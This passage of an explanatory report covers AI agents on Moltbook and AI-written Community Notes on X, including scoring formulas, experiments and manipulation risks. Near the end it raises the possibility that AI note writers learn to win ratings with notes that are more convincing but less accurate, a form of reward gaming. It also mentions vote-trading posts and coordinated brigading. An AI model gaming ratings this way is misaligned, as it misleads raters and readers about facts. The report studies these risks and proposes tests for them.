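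Researchers also disagree about how many people were behind the agents. Wiz counted about 17,000 owners for 1.5 million registered agents. Zerhoudi and colleagues found 106,916 linked X accounts, nearly all of which had only one agent, and concluded that there were no bot farms. But 71% of those X accounts had a default picture and no description, so one person could have created many of them. Li found that four accounts had written about a third of all comments, and had posted nearly all of theirs on 5 February. When two or more of these accounts commented on the same post, the typical gap between their comments was 12 seconds.

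Some accounts openly tried to trade votes. Li found 118 identical posts headed "Karma for Karma". People may well have been responsible for these posts, so even clear evidence that accounts on Moltbook sought upvotes wouldn't show that language models had started doing so by themselves.

### An experiment with personality, model and rules

Wilson and colleagues avoided the problem of unknown owners by running their own agents. In spring 2026 they put 13 agents on Moltbook for a week, with about 400 sessions each. One was a control with default settings. Four had different personality files, four ran on different models, and four had different rules about autonomy and memory. All 13 used the same checklist, which included checking for comments on their own posts and upvoting whatever they found interesting.

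| What varied | Average words per post or comment |
|---|---|
| Nothing (control) | 92 |
| Personality file | 9 to 261 |
| Model | 96 to 216 |
| Rules and memory | 66 to 93 |

The personality file made the largest difference. One agent, told to speak rarely, averaged 9 words, and another, designed to explain things, averaged 261. An argumentative agent used phrases of disagreement about three times as often as the control.

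Differences in method may explain why MoltNet, by contrast, found that agents' posts had little to do with their personas. Feng and colleagues compared posts with the short public descriptions on agents' profiles, which may have no influence on what an agent writes. Wilson and colleagues changed the private file that OpenClaw loads at the start of every session, and the prompt for these agents included a reminder to follow it. They also measured style rather than subject, and an agent that ignores the topics on its profile can still be as terse or quarrelsome as its owner intended.

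With only one agent per setting, the experiment can't separate the effect of a setting from chance differences between runs. For example, the two agents without memory posted in 5 and 11 communities, and the two otherwise similar agents with memory posted in 8 and 4, so there is no consistent pattern. The differences between personalities are probably too large to be due to chance.

Wilson and colleagues didn't vary votes, but their results suggest that votes would need to have a large effect for anyone to detect it on the open site. If owners' instructions can change the length of posts by a factor of 28, a slight response to upvotes will be hard to find among thousands of agents with different owners, models and instructions.

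### An experiment that would settle it

To find out whether votes change agents, researchers would have to assign votes at random, as Muchnik and colleagues did to people's comments, and then measure what the agents write next. They could start with many copies of one agent, all with the same model, personality file and memory, and tell each copy to choose between writing a joke and writing a practical tip in every session.

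The software would add twenty upvotes to each joke written by half the copies, and to each tip written by the other half. Only the agent that wrote a post should see its extra votes. If they were public, they would push posts up the feed and attract comments, and the agent might respond to the comments instead of the votes. If the agents rewarded for jokes wrote more jokes than those rewarded for tips, the votes must have caused the difference, because a general drift or a flood of spam would affect both groups equally.

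Detecting a small effect would take a lot of posts. Suppose 50% of posts are jokes in one group and 55% in the other. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, the researchers would need about 1,600 posts per group, and more if each agent tends to repeat itself. That is feasible with a few dozen agents per group.

The researchers should run the experiment once with Moltbook's ordinary checklist and once with an added step that makes the agent read its scores before writing. If only the second version produced an effect, that would mean agents can learn from upvotes but normally don't look at them. Deleting the scores from the agents' memory afterwards should return the share of jokes to its original level. If it didn't, the agents might be copying their own recent posts, which would keep the habit going without any more votes.

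## AI writers of Community Notes: ratings that reward agreement across divides

In Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X, volunteers write short notes that correct posts or add context, and other volunteers rate them. X shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful, which is a form of bridging. By contrast, an upvote on Moltbook or a like on most social networks counts the same whoever casts it. AI agents have been able to write notes since September 2025, and by June 2026 they were writing more than half of the notes X showed.

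### How the score works

Raters choose "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful", which count as 1, 0.5 and 0. The system then fits a formula to all the ratings at once. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, give it as:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is raters' general tendency to call notes helpful, i_u is this rater's leniency, and i_n is how helpful people in general find the note. The last term is the match between the rater's viewpoint, f_u, and the note's viewpoint, f_n. It is positive when they lean the same way and negative when they lean opposite ways. The system infers viewpoints from past ratings, without data on who is left-wing or right-wing, but these viewpoints correlate closely with politics, according to Li and Bakker's *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026).

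To appear under a post, a note currently needs an i_n of at least 0.40, as Laprevotte (2026) explains in *Needs More Ratings*. Its viewpoint, f_n, must also be between −0.5 and 0.5, and it has to pass several smaller checks. The fitting process penalizes large values of i_n five times as heavily as large values of f_n, so if a difference in viewpoint can explain a note's good ratings, the formula mostly attributes them to viewpoint, which doesn't help the note qualify.

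Suppose μ is 0.2, all raters are equally lenient (i_u = 0), and every rater has a viewpoint of either +1 or −1. Note A is very popular with one side, and note B is moderately popular with both.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings from the +1 side | 80, averaging 1.0 | 50, averaging 0.7 |
| Ratings from the −1 side | 20, averaging 0.1 | 50, averaging 0.7 |
| Simple average | 0.82 | 0.70 |
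| i_n without penalties | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| i_n with penalties | 0.31 | 0.46 |
| Does X show it? | No | Yes |

Without penalties, the equations 0.2 + i_n + f_n = 1.0 and 0.2 + i_n − f_n = 0.1 give note A the values i_n = 0.35 and f_n = 0.45. Note A would win a simple vote, but it loses here because more than half of its appeal to the +1 side comes from viewpoint.

Extra support from the side that already favours a note hardly raises its score. Twenty more "helpful" ratings from the +1 side would raise note A's score by about 0.002, while twenty from the −1 side would raise it from 0.31 to 0.53.

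The penalty on i_n also holds back notes with few ratings. Laprevotte calculates that it is equivalent to adding about nine ratings of zero to every note. Note B would therefore need 36 ratings before X showed it, even if both sides liked it from the start. Only about 9% of notes appear, on average 26 hours after the post. Since late 2025, X has used a second scoring model that allows it to publish notes with fewer ratings.

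### How ratings limit what an AI writer can submit

X admitted the first AI writer on 2 September 2025, according to its Community Notes team in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026). Anyone can build an AI writer, which receives a feed of posts that users seem to doubt, researches them and proposes notes. X labels these notes as AI-written, and only people rate them.

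A new writer must first submit 50 practice notes. Software checks that the links work, that the notes aren't abusive, and that they address the post's claims without adding opinions, but it doesn't check whether the notes are true.

After that, the writer's daily limit depends on its hit rate:

hit rate = (notes rated helpful − notes rated not helpful) / all notes, including undecided ones

A writer with a hit rate of 5% can submit 15 notes a day. The limit rises to 50 at 10%, 200 at 15%, and 500 at 20% or more. It drops to two if at least eight of the writer's last ten verdicts were "not helpful". Writers with good records also get access to larger feeds.

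This selection strongly favours writers with higher hit rates. A writer that uses its whole allowance adds a net five helpful notes a day at a 10% hit rate and a hundred at 20%. Of the 65 accounts that started the entry test, 32 published notes for rating, and 19 were still active in June 2026.

### Training on community feedback

Li and colleagues, three of whom worked on Community Notes at X, proposed also using the ratings for training. A reward model would predict how different kinds of people would rate a draft, and software would combine the predictions into an expected i_n score, which would serve as the reward in reinforcement learning. A draft that only one side rated highly would receive a low reward. The researchers also suggested rewarding unusual notes, since a model that only maximized the score would probably settle on one bland, safe style.

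X now does something similar. Its Community Writer, by far the largest AI writer, drafts notes with an ordinary version of Grok and with CN Grok, which had extra training based on what people had found helpful in the past. Miller and colleagues don't say whether that training used expected i_n as the reward.

Ratings also affect the Community Writer without changing its weights. One filter has 100 recent successful notes and 100 recent failures in its prompt, and blocks drafts that repeat an earlier mistake. Another model, trained on past results, predicts which posts can get a helpful note. The software picks the best of up to three drafts from each writing model. It then checks incoming ratings every minute and deletes notes that seem likely to fail, sometimes after only three ratings. Because the system uses the same feedback in so many ways, and no comparison between the two versions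 of Grok has been published, it's impossible to say how much the training contributed.

In February 2026 X also began letting raters tell the AI what to change. Grok drafts a "collaborative note", people rate it and suggest edits, and Grok may write a new version. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 19,146 versions up to early May. Notes generally became more helpful as they were revised, especially after suggestions that challenged the draft's main claim.

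Some of that improvement could be chance. X replaces poorly rated drafts more readily, and when a draft scored badly through bad luck, the next one will tend to score better even if it is no better written. A smaller share of collaborative notes was shown publicly than of notes written by people alone or AI alone, and a shortage of ratings seems to be a major reason.

### Do raters prefer AI notes?

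From September 2025 to March 2026, AI accounts wrote 7.4% of all notes and 13.9% of those that X showed, according to *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study by the US think tank R Street Institute. The news site Indicator found that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of the visible notes in the first three weeks of May. In June, the Community Writer alone wrote 41% of proposed notes and 52% of those shown. By September 2026, X was showing 86% more notes a day than just before the first AI writer arrived.

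In R Street's data, X showed 18.0% of AI notes, compared with 8.9% of human notes. But the two groups wrote about different posts. AI writers choose from posts that users have already questioned, while people can write about any post.

Li and Bakker made a closer comparison by running their own AI writer from November 2025 to January 2026. It used Grok for research and GPT-5 mini for writing, with no training on ratings. They compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts. This time people did better, with X showing 18% of the human notes and 13% of the AI ones.

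Timing explains at least part of this. When a post had both kinds of note, a human note had usually come first, and the typical human note collected 51 ratings, compared with 22 for an AI note. Li and Bakker therefore recalculated the scores using only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post. AI notes then scored 0.21 on average and human notes 0.18. A slightly higher share of AI notes would also have qualified for display, but that difference wasn't statistically significant.

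When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on the same post, 71% of the comparisons were ties, and the AI note won 54% of the rest. So raters seem to slightly prefer AI notes. The twofold gap that R Street found is probably due in large part to the choice of posts, although other AI writers may also be better than Li and Bakker's.

On the scale from 0 to 1, centrist and left-leaning raters rated AI notes about 0.1 higher than human notes, but right-leaning raters rated them only about 0.01 higher. One possible reason for the difference is that the AI cited Reuters, the BBC and the fact-checking site Snopes far more often than people did, while people more often cited posts on X.

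### Accuracy and speed

None of these studies had experts check whether the AI notes were true. Before AI writers arrived, medical professionals checked notes about COVID-19 vaccines and found 97% of them entirely accurate, but that result may not apply to AI notes on other subjects.

The evidence on the accuracy of AI notes is indirect. In Li and Bakker's study, when people gave a note less than the top rating, they marked AI notes as incorrect about as often as human notes (24.0% and 22.6%). The AI notes also cited sources with slightly better reputations for accuracy. But a note can misrepresent a good source, and most raters probably don't read every link.

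Among the same less favourable ratings, 37% of those for AI notes complained that the note was unnecessary, compared with 26% of those for human notes. R Street describes a note that correctly identified the origin of a meme character but missed that the post was a joke. The developer of one early AI writer responded to poor results by adding a stronger satire filter, so ratings can also change an agent through its developer.

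On posts where somebody else also proposed a note, the Community Writer submitted the first surviving note 60% of the time, whereas Li and Bakker's writer was usually later than people. Access to larger feeds makes a big difference to how early a writer can submit, since posts typically reach the largest feed about three hours after publication and the smallest after ten. After a note is submitted, raters typically take around six hours to reach a verdict, about the same for AI notes as for human ones.

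### The risks Li and colleagues named

Before X admitted any AI writers, Li and colleagues warned that AI-written notes could overload raters, discourage human writers, make notes bland, or persuade people of false claims.

Raters are scarce. A note needs about ten ratings to have a realistic chance of being displayed, and in June 2026, 54% of undecided notes had fewer. But AI writers use ratings efficiently. The Community Writer received 22% of all ratings while producing 52% of displayed notes, partly because it deletes likely failures early. Li and colleagues also suggest reusing approved notes when the same claim appears again, so that raters don't have to judge it twice.

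It's too early to tell whether AI is driving human writers away. People kept writing between 54,000 and 70,000 notes a month through March 2026, according to R Street. Indicator reported that the number of people writing notes each month fell 8.4% as the programme shrank during 2025, but AI writers were absent for most of that year. Neither figure covers the period after AI notes became the majority.

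Indicator also criticized how much influence a few AI contributors have, whose notes reflect the languages and topics their developers chose. Keith Coleman, a vice president of product at X, replied that people "clearly value notes from AI writers". High ratings support his claim for the notes people saw, but they don't show whether AI writers are neglecting other posts.

Bridging offers some protection against persuasive falsehoods, because a writer can't succeed just by flattering one political side, as a chatbot can by flattering its user. But the formula removes only disagreements linked to viewpoint. If a note gives a false but plausible explanation of a shark video, left-wing and right-wing raters may both believe it, and the note will then have a high i_n. Li and colleagues suggest having one AI system attack a note while another defends it, so that raters can see possible errors before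 they vote.

### True notes that divide people

A note can also fail when it's an accurate correction that one side doesn't want to hear. The ratings for note A don't show whether it was such a correction or partisan spin, and the formula treats both alike. R Street found that X's filter for one-sided support blocks some AI notes that most raters liked. R Street argues that corrections about wars and politics, perhaps the most valuable ones, are therefore the least likely to reach users.

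The system's designers had reasons for accepting this drawback. Jay Baxter, one of its developers, says in Asterisk's *The Making of Community Notes* that they couldn't simply add up votes, because the code and data were public and the system also had to resist manipulation. A majority vote would let whichever side recruited more raters decide what everyone sees.

AI may also write divisive corrections in a way that more people accept. In R Street's data, X showed 15.8% of AI-written notes about politics and 5.7% of human-written ones. The choice of posts could explain some of this gap too, but raters in both studies were less likely to call AI notes argumentative or biased than human notes.

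On the other hand, AI writers may learn to avoid divisive posts. The Community Writer's post filter keeps only 17% of the posts in the largest feed, and drops about a quarter of the posts there that earned a helpful human note. Developers trained the filter to predict which posts would earn such notes. If true notes on divisive subjects rarely reach display, the filter could learn to reject posts on those subjects, and the AI would never write notes on them for people to rate. Miller and colleagues don't report how often the filter drops political posts.

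Laprevotte proposes a different rule, which publishes a note if its ratings are at least as strong as those of several notes that X has already published. The comparison covers eight measures, including support and opposition from each side. In a replay of 857,256 notes, the rule published 35,945 that X hadn't, and a broad sample of raters liked these about as much as the notes that only X's system published. But the rule still requires support from both sides, so it mainly helps notes that have too few ratings, not notes that raters disagree about.

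### Has anyone gamed the score?

Columbia Journalism Review describes a Telegram channel that asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to vote down a note correcting one of the channel's claims. The note had already earned "helpful" status, and lost it about a day later. The Tow Center, a journalism research centre, found at least twenty similar appeals by this channel and another. The timing doesn't prove that subscribers caused the change, but they plausibly could have, since 12 extra "not helpful" ratings from one side would be enough to hide note B in the example above, despite its 100 existing ratings.

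Laprevotte cites simulations in which a coordinated 5–20% of raters could suppress helpful notes, and other work showing that accounts can pretend to agree across party lines. The example leaves out X's methods for detecting and limiting coordinated accounts. In *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) point to a related weakness, which is that the formula allows for raters' viewpoints but gives careful and careless raters equal influence over a note's score. They propose a version that accounts for each rater's quality.

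Nobody seems to have measured whether AI writers raise their scores by writing notes that are more convincing but less accurate. R Street mentions the possibility, but its measures of success all depend on ratings, so a writer that had learned to fool raters would do well on all of them.

X is in a good position to test whether CN Grok's extra training earns its notes higher ratings but makes them less accurate. When notes from both CN Grok and the ordinary Grok passed the Community Writer's filters, X let the Community Writer submit both on a random 10% of posts. Fact-checkers could judge these pairs without knowing which model wrote which note. If CN Grok's notes earned higher ratings but contained more errors, the extra training would be the most likely cause, though the two models' prompts also differ. The fact-checkers should also check rejected drafts, because the filters may have removed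 the worst errors before anyone rated them.
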